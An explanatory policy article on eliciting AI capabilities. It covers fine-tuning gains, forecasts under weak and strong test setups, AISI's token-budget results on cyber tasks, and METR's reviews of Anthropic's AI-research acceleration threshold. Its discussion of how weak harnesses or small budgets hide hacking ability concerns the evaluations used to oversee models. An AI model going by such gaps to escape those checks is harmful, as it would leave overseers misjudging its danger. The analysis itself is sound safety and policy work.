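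Fine-tuning for these techniques typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so those shares would be $500,000 and $5,000. Far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one. The researchers therefore suggest leaving a "safety buffer" for later improvements by introducing protections before a model reaches the level considered dangerous.

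The right size for the buffer is hard to estimate. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in their individual estimates, and a gain of 20 on a mathematics test doesn't make a model as capable in general as one trained with 20 times the computation. They also left open how much several techniques can add when combined. The gain also depends on the model. Chain-of-thought prompting, for example, usually helps larger models more, so a buffer based on last year's model may be too small for this year's.

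### How much a weak setup can hide

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) estimated how much predictions would change with elicitation, the search for a setup that brings out what a model can do. For software repair, the weak-elicitation forecast used 17 models in one simple harness, and the strong-elicitation forecast used results that other groups had posted on a public leaderboard. The paper also made both forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking exercises.

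| Test | Elicitation | Forecast for January 2026 | Forecast date for reaching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Weak | 54% | January 2028 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Strong | 87% | March 2026 |
| Cybench | Weak | 55% | June 2027 |
| Cybench | Strong | 66% | December 2026 |

Better elicitation shifted the forecast date by 22 months for software repair but only six for hacking, so no standard correction would suit both. The dates are also very uncertain. For Cybench, the hacking benchmark, the 95% interval with strong elicitation ran from April 2026 to April 2029.

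By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, much closer to the strong forecast than to the weak one. OpenAI's audit found that memorized repairs may have helped. But anyone who had planned around the simple harness would have badly underestimated how high the best systems would score.

In cybersecurity, a small token budget can make testers underestimate a model as much as a poor harness can. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, ran models from before and during November 2025 with large token budgets. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026, reports that the newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers in the field typically allow. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but less.

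The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. AISI illustrates this with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at about 650 million tokens.

Many attackers could afford these budgets. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average with the 50-million-token limit, and none cost more than $60. Irregular suggests also calculating the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 per attempt and a success rate of 30%, each success costs about $33. Testers spend more because they need to run many tasks several times each.

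AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the models and how much from the harness, which summarized long histories so that the models could keep working. But when it compared models in the same type of harness, the newer ones still gained more.

A large budget and a good harness can't reveal a model's limit if the tasks are too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 and still could not set an upper bound on what the model could do. METR judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of information from Anthropic. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran only a few tests itself and relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview and Anthropic's scores for 212 benchmarks. When outside testers depend on a developer's scores, they also depend on the setups the developer chose.

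### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic treats the ability to do AI research as a possible danger, because models that speed up that research could bring other dangerous abilities before safeguards are ready. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

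The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its harness and tools. Employees therefore had to estimate what the model would do in a setup nobody had built yet.

METR criticized this survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who saw a 40% chance gave the same answer as one who saw none. Five employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR also doubted that employees could judge the upper limits of elicitation for a model they had used only briefly.

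METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but on different evidence. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Public use is informative because thousands of people try different harnesses and prompts. But a developer doesn't have this evidence when deciding whether to release a model.

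Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has a threshold for the speed of progress. It is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computation or other inputs. To apply the threshold, Anthropic therefore has to judge what to credit for the increase.

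In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). No measurement of this kind is precise enough to separate 1.97 from 2. The choice of models alone can make a larger difference. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised a later estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold.

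METR based this on an eleven-week investigation at Anthropic, which also produced the estimate that scores on the company's internal capability index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration but called this judgment substantially uncertain, according to Bot Mutiny. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

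Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

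Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. The argument concerns the computation that researchers use for experiments, not the computation used to train the final model. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more computation to test them. Tadepalli uses this formula, in which labor includes work by both people and AI:

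software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose labor and research compute both double, so that progress doubles too. If we increase labor first, progress rises from 1 to 1.46, and labor gets 46% of the credit. If we increase compute first, progress rises from 1 to 1.37, and labor gets the remaining 63%. The share depends on the order, as it did for Gemini's lead over GPT-4. The formula also doesn't show why compute increased. If Anthropic bought the extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, AI deserves some credit for the compute's contribution as well.

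Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors limits on research compute, which would be less useful if AI labor alone were driving the acceleration. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers track how they allocate compute, how many researchers they employ and how those researchers spend their time. Governments could collect some of these figures in confidence. The figures would help separate the causes of the acceleration, which benchmark scores can't do.

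An error in the measured acceleration grows when people use that measurement to estimate how much AI is helping. Cotra assumes that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, then squares it because researchers also need compute to test their ideas, to get a labor speed-up of roughly 4 to 9 times. If progress had accelerated by only 1.4 times, METR's estimate with models from all developers, the same assumptions would give a labor speed-up of roughly 2 to 3 times. Cotra's final estimate for the doubling is higher, at around 10 times, because new ideas get harder to find.

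Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The company had said in a securities filing that it might cross it imminently, and in an amended filing on November 10 it declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy allows this because expecting the acceleration is enough. The declaration therefore doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement. It is a cautious use of the rule, since a company that waited to separate AI's contribution precisely from that of compute might not act until long after the danger had arrived.

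### Rules on elicitation and re-testing

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to test for serious risks with up-to-date elicitation, which can involve changing the prompts, tools, harness and amount of computation. The elicitation should at least match what realistic attackers could do and how the developers expect customers to use the model.

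They also agree to update their risk report if they have good reason to think the case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because new tools or more computation have made the model more capable. For their most capable models, they normally update the report at least every six months even without such a reason.

These rules fit the earlier example well as long as the developer hosts the model. If a new harness doubles how often last year's model succeeds at network attacks, the developer can retest the model and add safeguards. But a new harness can spread within days, so a six-monthly check will often come too late unless the developer watches what outsiders build. If the model is open-weight, the developer can retest it and warn defenders but can't take the ability away from attackers. Developers of open-weight models therefore have the strongest reason to use a safety buffer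 before release.

### The highest score or a standard one

AISI argues that policymakers need to know the most a model can do rather than its score at one fixed budget. Attackers can choose their own harness and are not bound by a tester's limit of 2.5 million tokens. If a model can break into a network with one credible setup, its failures with ten weaker setups offer little reassurance.

The highest score a model has reached depends partly on how much people have tested it. If fifty groups test one model and two groups test an equally capable rival, the first will probably have the higher best score, through luck as well as better setups. A regulator that imposes duties based on the highest score may therefore punish developers for testing thoroughly and reward those that stop early. The regulator also has to decide which harnesses count, since a harness that contains the solution can make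 any model look dangerous.

A standard setup avoids much of this wrong credit and makes results from different years comparable. But it goes out of date, because developers can train for it and new models may gain more than old ones from whatever it leaves out, as they did from AISI's larger budgets.

The highest credible score is the better guide for release decisions, provided that testers repeat the run to rule out luck and state the harness and cost. Regulators can reduce the incentive to stop looking for higher scores by requiring a minimum effort or by running the search themselves. Thresholds that depend on how fast models improve, such as Anthropic's, also need a score from a standard setup, because scores can rise when testers get better at finding good setups.

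Using both doesn't have to cost much. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five long attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model. Those runs would also show roughly how the model performed at smaller budgets, including the standard one. Trying a second harness would cost about another $5,000.
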